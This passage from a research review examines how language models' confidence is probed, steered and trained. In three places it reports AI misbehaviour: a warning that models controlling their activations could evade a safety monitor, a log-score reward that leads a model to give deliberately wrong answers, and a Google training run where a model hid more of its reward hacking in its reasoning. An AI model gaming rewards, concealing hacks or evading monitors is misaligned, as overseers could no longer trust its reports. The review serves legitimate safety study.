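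Results also vary a good deal between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested probes on new datasets. A Llama probe kept 81 percent of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while probes for Gemma and Qwen did worse than that guess on average. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports one favourable case, in which probes trained on simple factual statements judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers to exam questions better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

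The problem persists in larger models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also tested Llama 3.3 70B and found good transfer between several kinds of true and false statements. But those probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying had an AUROC of 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance. An 8B Llama model showed a similar pattern.

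### Controlling for the question

The researchers in the imaging study removed the effect of the angle to separate a person's uncertainty from the stimulus. For language models, the corresponding step is to control for properties of the question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that the length of a programming task alone predicted whether a model would solve it on the first attempt. The paper's probe still worked with the effect of length removed.

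The effect of question difficulty is harder to remove. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. Once the analysis accounted for difficulty, internal activity from early in the models' reasoning added little to predictions of which questions they would answer correctly. But it could still help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

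A useful probe should also improve on the model's output probabilities, which are easier to obtain. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe of one coding model had an AUROC of 0.842, while the best measure based on output probabilities had 0.838. For another coding model, the probe was slightly worse, at 0.677 against 0.703.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used a probe to correct a model's stated confidence. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly in their base versions, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They had each model answer every question 50 times and used the share of correct answers as its accuracy on that question. They then trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the residual stream at the end of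 the prompt.

In Qwen, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, and accuracy probes explained up to 55 percent of the variance on new questions. Other probes explained up to 85 percent of the variance in the confidence Qwen stated when it had to rate its chances without solving the problem. The weight vectors for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for a good confidence rating but does not use it.

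The angle alone is weak evidence for this, since two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Perpendicular probes can also carry the same information. For example, if two coordinates always had equal values, two probes that each read a different one would be perpendicular but have identical outputs.

Miao and Ungar therefore compared larger subspaces, one made of ten directions that predicted accuracy and the other of ten that predicted stated confidence. The average angle between them was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1 degrees for random sets. They then removed each set in turn from the residual stream and measured how well the other quantity could still be predicted. Predictions of stated confidence kept 96 to 99 percent of their R² without the accuracy directions, and predictions of accuracy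 kept 72 to 96 percent without the confidence directions.

This removal test is better evidence than the angles because it measures how much each prediction depends on the other's directions. But the separation is not complete, since the most closely related combinations of the two sets had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers, and up to 0.40 in one.

The relation between accuracy and confidence also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activity for low-confidence questions from the average for high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy. The two differences had a cosine of up to +0.26 when Qwen only had to rate its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same reply. In the second case, activity linked to high stated confidence resembled activity linked to low accuracy.

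They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats effort on a hard problem as a sign that it is doing well. This explanation is doubtful because they measured the activity at the end of the prompt, when the model had not yet written any reasoning. They had asked the model to give its rating first and then solve the problem, so the reversal is more likely to come from the instruction to solve the problem than from reasoning about it.

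### Correcting one stated number

To change the stated number, Miao and Ungar first built a steering vector. They asked the model to rate its confidence on the same question with different notes attached, ranging from a warning that it was probably wrong to encouragement to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activity for ratings below 25 percent from the average for ratings above 75 percent, then averaged these differences over questions. Because the notes differed between high and low ratings, the vector may partly represent an instruction to be bold or cautious, but it can still move the rating.

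They also measured how the average rating changes with the strength of the steering. For Llama on maths problems, the results were as follows.

| Steering strength | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 18.2% | 29.3% | 37.4% | 45.3% | 55.1% | 71.4% | 85.8% |

Suppose that Llama would rate its confidence in a certain problem at 45 percent, but the probe puts its chance of success at 30 percent. (Miao and Ungar first adjust the probe's outputs on separate questions so that they match observed accuracy.) The target of 30 percent lies between the ratings for strengths of −0.50 and −0.25. On a straight line between those points, the required strength is

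−0.50 + 0.25 × (30 − 29.3) / (37.4 − 29.3) = −0.48

The researchers would add −0.48 times the steering vector while the model rates its confidence, repeat this 50 times and report the average rating. That average should be close to 30 percent. A target of 80 percent would need a strength of about +0.65. In practice, they measured the curve in steps of 0.1 and fitted a smooth line through the points.

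This steering is strong, because the vector is as long as the average residual-stream vector at that layer, and a strength of −0.48 adds a change almost half that length. The curve is also an average over many questions, so the effect on a particular question may differ.

The table shows the results on maths problems, with errors in percentage points. The error per question is the average gap between the stated confidence and the model's accuracy on the same question.

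| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Reduction in ECE | Error per question, unsteered | Error per question, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times | 36.9 | 11.8 |

Miao and Ungar claim that their method reduces calibration error by a factor of 4 to 7. Only Llama's result falls in that range. Mistral's is well above it, and Qwen's is below. All three improvements are large, but the steered ratings were still off by about 10 points on an average question. The ECE is lower for Llama and Mistral because ratings that are too high and too low can cancel out within a bin.

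### Whether the steering is needed

All the information about whether the model will be right comes from the probe, and steering can only bring the stated number closer to the probe's estimate. Showing the user that estimate might work as well, and would take one pass through the model instead of 50 ratings. Miao and Ungar do not report the calibration error of the probe's own output, so their results do not show that steering improves on it.

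Steering would have a clearer advantage if it also made the model word its answer more cautiously or abstain when it should. Here the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in separate runs, and steering affected only the rating.

The average of 50 ratings may also look better than the single rating a user normally gets, which can be well above or below that average. Anyone who can run the model 50 times could instead have it answer the question 50 times and check how often the answers agree, which requires neither a probe nor access to the weights.

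Training the probe requires questions with known answers, and the model has to attempt each one many times. Miao and Ungar tested the complete method only on maths problems, with a probe also trained on maths problems. Their steering vector transferred unevenly to other subjects. A vector built from maths problems could move Llama's average stated confidence on trivia from 6 to 77 percent, but Qwen's only from 53 to 64 percent. The probe is more likely than the vector to fail on other subjects, because correctness probes often fail on new tasks.

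It also estimates the model's average accuracy on a question, not the chance that a particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, the ideal output is 50 percent for every attempt, whether it succeeds or fails. Probes of the post-answer state can take the particular answer into account. The three models also have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's leading models, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

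### Decodable and used information

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. The researcher who trains the probe knows the right answers and can combine thousands of dimensions of the model's activations in whatever way best predicts them. Later layers may not use that combination. Similarly, the decoder in the imaging study combined signals from across the visual cortex, but the brain areas that produce confidence may rely on something else that varies with those signals.

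Walker, Pohl and Denison (2022) argue that researchers should empirically test claims that neural activity represents uncertainty. The imaging study provides some evidence that the brain uses the decoded uncertainty. Activity in the insula, anterior cingulate and prefrontal cortex varied with both this uncertainty and people's confidence, and accounting for this activity weakened the link between uncertainty and confidence. This suggests a route from the visual cortex through these areas to the confidence report, but only an intervention could show that changing the uncertainty changes the confidence.

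Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk show that information can be present in a language model without predicting what the model does. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), they gave four small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe distinguished altered from unaltered problems with an AUROC above 0.98, but among the altered problems it was near chance at predicting which would end in a wrong answer.

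Goel and colleagues conclude that the models represent the error internally but do not use this information in their answers. However, they had trained the probe to detect altered problems, and every problem in the second test was altered, so there was no reason to expect the probe to rank them by outcome. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct might have done better.

A probe can also recover the right answer when a model gives the wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe of the last layer found the correct value, out of about 50, on 74 percent of the trials where the model had chosen a wrong one.

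The information may still have been in the model's output scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a model must answer 0 or 1. Its logit for 0 is always 0, and its logit for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when the right answer is 1. The model always answers 0, even though its logit for 1 shows which answer is right. The error comes from how the model turns its logits into a choice.

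Interventions give stronger evidence that a model uses internal information about correctness. Cho and colleagues found that steering Qwen2 7B along a correctness direction changed how often it gave false answers by 9.1 percentage points. They also removed the information about correctness from models' activity, after which a detector could tell right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. They argue that this shows the information is necessary, but removing the information a detector relies on is bound to make it fail. To show that the model itself depends on the information, they would have to show that its answers get worse without it.

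Kumaran and colleagues had better evidence that Gemma uses the post-answer state, because changing it changed the model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar similarly steered along the stated-confidence direction, but not along the accuracy direction. If steering along the accuracy direction changed the model's answers or how often it abstained, but not its stated confidence, this would support their view that the model uses the information without reflecting it in its stated confidence. If it changed none of these, the probe would still be useful to researchers, but there would be no evidence that the model uses the information the probe found.

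## Changing confidence and its expression through feedback, steering and training

A decoder can predict confidence from brain activity without showing that the activity produces the confidence. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) investigated this in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* by changing the activity through neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to alter it. Researchers have since adapted neurofeedback to language models, and have also used steering and training to change how much confidence models express.

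### Rewarding people for a brain pattern

Cortese and colleagues first scanned 17 people with fMRI as they judged which way dots were moving and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. For each person, the researchers trained a decoder to tell ratings of 3 or 4 from ratings of 1 or 2, mainly using patterns of activity in the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex. Ten people went on to the neurofeedback training. The others either had decoders that were too inaccurate or were unable or unwilling to return.

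During training, people tried to make a disc as large as possible by changing their brain activity, with no instructions on how. The disc grew as their activity came closer to the decoder's pattern for high confidence, and a larger disc earned them more money. In separate sessions, the target was the pattern for low confidence. Each person trained for two days in each direction, with at least a week between the two directions. Some started with high confidence and others with low. When the researchers asked them which direction they had trained first, five guessed right and four wrong, so they do not seem to have known what the training was for.

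Nine of the ten people became more confident in their judgements about the dots after training towards high confidence, and seven became less confident after training towards low confidence. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least 16 of the 20 changes would match the training only 0.6 percent of the time. That calculation treats each person's two changes as independent, which is doubtful because most of the first week's effect lasted into the second.

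Cortese and colleagues estimated that training towards high confidence in the first week raised ratings by 0.37 points, or about 20 percent, and that training towards low confidence lowered them by about a third as much. The decrease was statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.047), after the researchers had scaled up the second week's changes to allow for weaker learning. There is therefore much better evidence that neurofeedback can raise confidence than that it can lower it.

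The training did not significantly change accuracy, so the higher ratings probably did not come from seeing the dots better, although a small change would be hard to detect in ten people. Meta-d′ fell after training towards high confidence, because ratings rose mainly on errors. If people had only started using higher numbers, meta-d′ should not have changed. This is only moderate evidence against that explanation, since the change in meta-d′ did not differ significantly between the two kinds of training. Less stable cut-offs on the rating scale could also lower meta-d′ without a change in private confidence. Cortese and colleagues think the training changed confidence itself, but acknowledge that this is hard to separate from a change in how people report it.

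They conclude that confidence arises at a late stage, separate from the perceptual decision. The results fit this view but can be explained without a second-order account. A late stage could convert the decision variable *d* into confidence, and disturbing that conversion would change the ratings without affecting the choices.

### Neurofeedback for language models

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback to test whether models can report and control their own activations. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and a collection of sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour in the first person. For each sentence, they calculated

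score = w · h

where h is the average residual-stream vector over the sentence's tokens at one layer, and w is a chosen direction. They turned the scores into labels of 0 or 1 and put up to 256 labelled sentences in the prompt.

In the reporting task, the model had to label a new sentence. In the explicit control task, it had to write a sentence whose activations matched a given label. The implicit control task was harder because the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could succeed only by changing how it processed those words.

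Llama 3.1 8B reported its activations more accurately as the number of examples grew. It was most accurate for the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and more accurate for directions along which its activations varied more. It was still much less accurate than an ideal observer with access to the activations. Li and colleagues infer that models can report only a small part of their internal activity.

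The models could also shift their activations in the requested direction, especially in later layers and in larger models. Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its activations beyond their usual range when it wrote its own sentences. The effects were much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence, and close to zero in the early layers. Li and colleagues warn that a model with this ability might evade a safety monitor that reads its activations.

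Cortese's human participants trained over several days, while the models in Li and colleagues' experiment learned only from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Unlike Cortese's experiment, theirs did not target confidence, which they leave to future work, so their results don't show that a model can report or control its internal confidence.

The models also may not have used their activations at all. The labels depend on the text, so a model could learn that immoral sentences usually get a 0, as it would learn any other way of sorting sentences. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) argues that the earlier experiments did not ensure privileged access, meaning information about a model's internal state that others could not get from the same text, and that superficial mechanisms could therefore explain the positive results.

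In the implicit control task, the model doesn't choose the sentence, but the supplied sentence still comes after the examples and the instruction. Attention can carry information from that earlier text into the sentence's activations, as it does in any prompt, so the small shifts might be an ordinary effect of context.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates these explanations by having a different model write some of the sentences. If the first model's score on those sentences still moves in the requested direction, this cannot be because the first model chose them by consulting its own activations. The other model may have learned from the conversation which sentences score well, or the first model may have processed them differently. As its title indicates, the paper finds only limited control.

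### Steering how uncertain an answer sounds

Steering changes a model's activations directly, so the model doesn't have to control them itself. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used steering to change how much doubt a model expresses with phrases such as "maybe" or "I don't know". They studied versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of short factual questions.

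The researchers had each model answer every question several times, and another language model scored how uncertain the answers sounded. They then built a steering vector by contrasting the questions whose answers sounded most uncertain with those whose answers sounded most certain. Adding the vector made answers sound more uncertain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A vector built from one of the three sets of questions also worked on the other two.

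Ji and colleagues say that this single direction governs expressed uncertainty. Steering shows that the direction can change the wording, but other directions might too. The vector may also encode a tendency to refuse, because the most uncertain answers include refusals. The same problem complicates steering abstention in Gemma.

The method aims to correct a mismatch between how uncertain a model sounds and how much its answers vary in meaning, which Ji and colleagues measure with semantic entropy. In Llama, the correlation between the two was 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on three sets of questions. Steering raised these to 0.63, 0.69 and 0.34.

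The paper reports about 30 percent fewer confident errors on average. The table converts the paper's average rates for two of the models into answers per 1,000 questions.

| Outcome | Llama, unsteered | Llama, steered | Mistral, unsteered | Mistral, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 485 | 464 | 453 | 434 |
| Wrong answer, confident | 324 | 223 | 469 | 291 |
| Wrong answer, with doubt expressed | 0 | 34 | 0 | 63 |
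| Refusal | 191 | 279 | 78 | 212 |

Llama gave 101 fewer confident wrong answers. Wrong answers that expressed doubt rose by only 34, and refusals accounted for the other 67. The method therefore works more by making the model decline to answer than by making it hedge. The refusals were fairly well targeted. Llama refused 88 more times and gave 21 fewer right answers, a loss equal to 24 percent of the added refusals. If it had refused at random, that figure would have been about 60 percent.

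Matching a model's wording to its semantic entropy would make it sound certain of some errors, because semantic entropy does not detect errors that the model repeats consistently. Miao and Ungar's two-stage steering can in principle avoid this, because it uses a probe's estimate of accuracy as its target instead.

### Rewarding the right number

Training can change a model's stated confidence without any intervention while the model is running. In standard reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on how accurately the model states its confidence, and even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right gets a higher reward on average than declining to answer.

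A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best expected result when the stated number equals the true chance. The Brier score is one example. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

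The model's stated number affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when q = p.

If the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance, a model with a 70 percent chance of being right would do best to exaggerate its confidence. Its expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7, but only 0.30 for stating 1.

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the Brier penalty with the usual reward:

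reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40. When q = p, the reward is p², so the model still gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

This reward also favours discrimination. If half of a model's answers have a 0.9 chance of being right and half have a 0.3 chance, stating 0.6 for all of them gives perfect calibration on average. But each stated confidence differs from the answer's actual chance of being right by 0.3, which lowers the expected reward by 0.09 per answer. The model can raise its reward only by telling the two kinds of answer apart.

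Another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, can favor deliberately wrong answers when combined with the reward for accuracy. If q is the model's stated confidence, the penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model with a 34 percent chance of being right that honestly reports q = 0.34 has an expected penalty of 0.64, so its total expected reward is 0.34 − 0.64 = −0.30. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

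Damani and colleagues observed this failure in a toy task. A model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and both its ECE and its accuracy were zero. With the Brier score, the model was right 34.4 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier penalty being capped at 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

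*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of accuracy and Brier score. It uses the confidence a model expresses during its written reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer. The aim is to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy".

The mathematics guarantees only that accurate numbers earn the highest reward on the questions used for training. Training may still not find that solution, and the model may not stay calibrated on other subjects. For example, a model could learn how often it is right on each type of training question and then have no good basis for its numbers on a new type.

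### Calibration without honesty

A model can be well calibrated without reporting its own internal signal. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of geography questions and 40 percent of chemistry questions right, and has learned to state those numbers as its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Suppose its internal activity also separates chemistry questions it has a 70 percent chance of getting right from those where its chance is 10 percent. The model states 40 percent for both, so its report leaves out this signal.

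A model can also be honest but badly calibrated, if it faithfully reports an internal estimate that is wrong.

Training with the Brier score discourages the habit of stating 40 percent confidence in chemistry, because that figure is off by 30 points. But the reward depends only on the stated number and whether the answer is right. If a question's length or wording predicts accuracy as well as the internal signal does, a model can earn the same reward by using length or wording instead of the signal.

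A researcher can distinguish them by changing the internal signal while keeping the text the same. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for beliefs by inserting a hidden state that encodes a competing belief. The model's report should then change if it depends on the internal state, but not if it depends only on the text. The paper presents its results as evidence of a causal link between models' beliefs and their reports.

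Kumaran and colleagues came close to running this test for confidence. They swapped post-answer states between trials and found that Gemma's ratings changed. But the post-answer state might contain a rating the model has already computed, so the result does not show that the rating depends on a separate estimate of correctness. Ji and colleagues' vector would be even less suitable for the test, because they built it from differences in how uncertain the answers sounded. Adding it would change the report whether or not the model was honest.

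A better test would start with a signal identified without using stated confidence. Researchers could look for activity that predicts correctness and show that changing it affects whether the model revises its answer. They would then patch this activity from a chemistry question the model has a 70 percent chance of getting right into another with a 10 percent chance. The stated confidence should rise towards 70 percent if it follows the signal, but stay at 40 percent if the model has only learned a number for each subject.

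The researchers could also reword a question to make it look harder, then patch the original internal signal back in. An honest report should then stay about the same. Running both tests before and after training with a scoring rule would show whether the training had strengthened the link between the signal and the report, or had only taught the model to report better numbers.

### How often leading models guess

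Current models differ greatly in how readily they answer when they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models can decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined questions)

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining when they don't get a question right. In September 2026, it reported that this rate, at maximum effort, had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy.

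A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 percent, and an overall score of 43. That score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 24 percent of the questions wrongly and declined about 9 percent. This implies a hallucination rate of roughly 73 percent, which is the share of questions it answered wrongly out of those it either answered wrongly or declined.

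A low rate can also be misleading, because it doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the same listing, at 1 percent. If one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly and declines the rest, its rate is 50 percent. If another answers 20 correctly and 8 incorrectly and declines the rest, its rate is only 10 percent, but 29 percent of its answers are wrong, compared with 25 percent of the first model's.

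The rate also does not measure honesty, because it counts every wrong answer as a failure to decline, including answers that the model's internal signals strongly favoured. Researchers would need to measure the model's confidence in each answer as well to find out how many of the wrong ones were guesses in the ordinary sense.

### When training changes only the report

In October 2026, Google described a small training run that changed what a model wrote about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

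*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If hacking itself also rose by 26 percent, 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, would become 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

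In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change.

Unlike this penalty, a scoring rule compares the stated number with the correct answer, so a model cannot raise its average reward by hiding doubts that accurately predict its errors. Hidden doubt is a greater risk when the reward depends on how confident or cautious the text sounds, because the model can then change its wording without making its answers more reliable. The same risk could arise with methods like *RL-ARC* if their rewards influence the confidence that models express while reasoning. Researchers could check for it by measuring whether doubts expressed in the reasoning still predict errors after training, and by comparing those doubts with internal signals that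 were not used in the reward.
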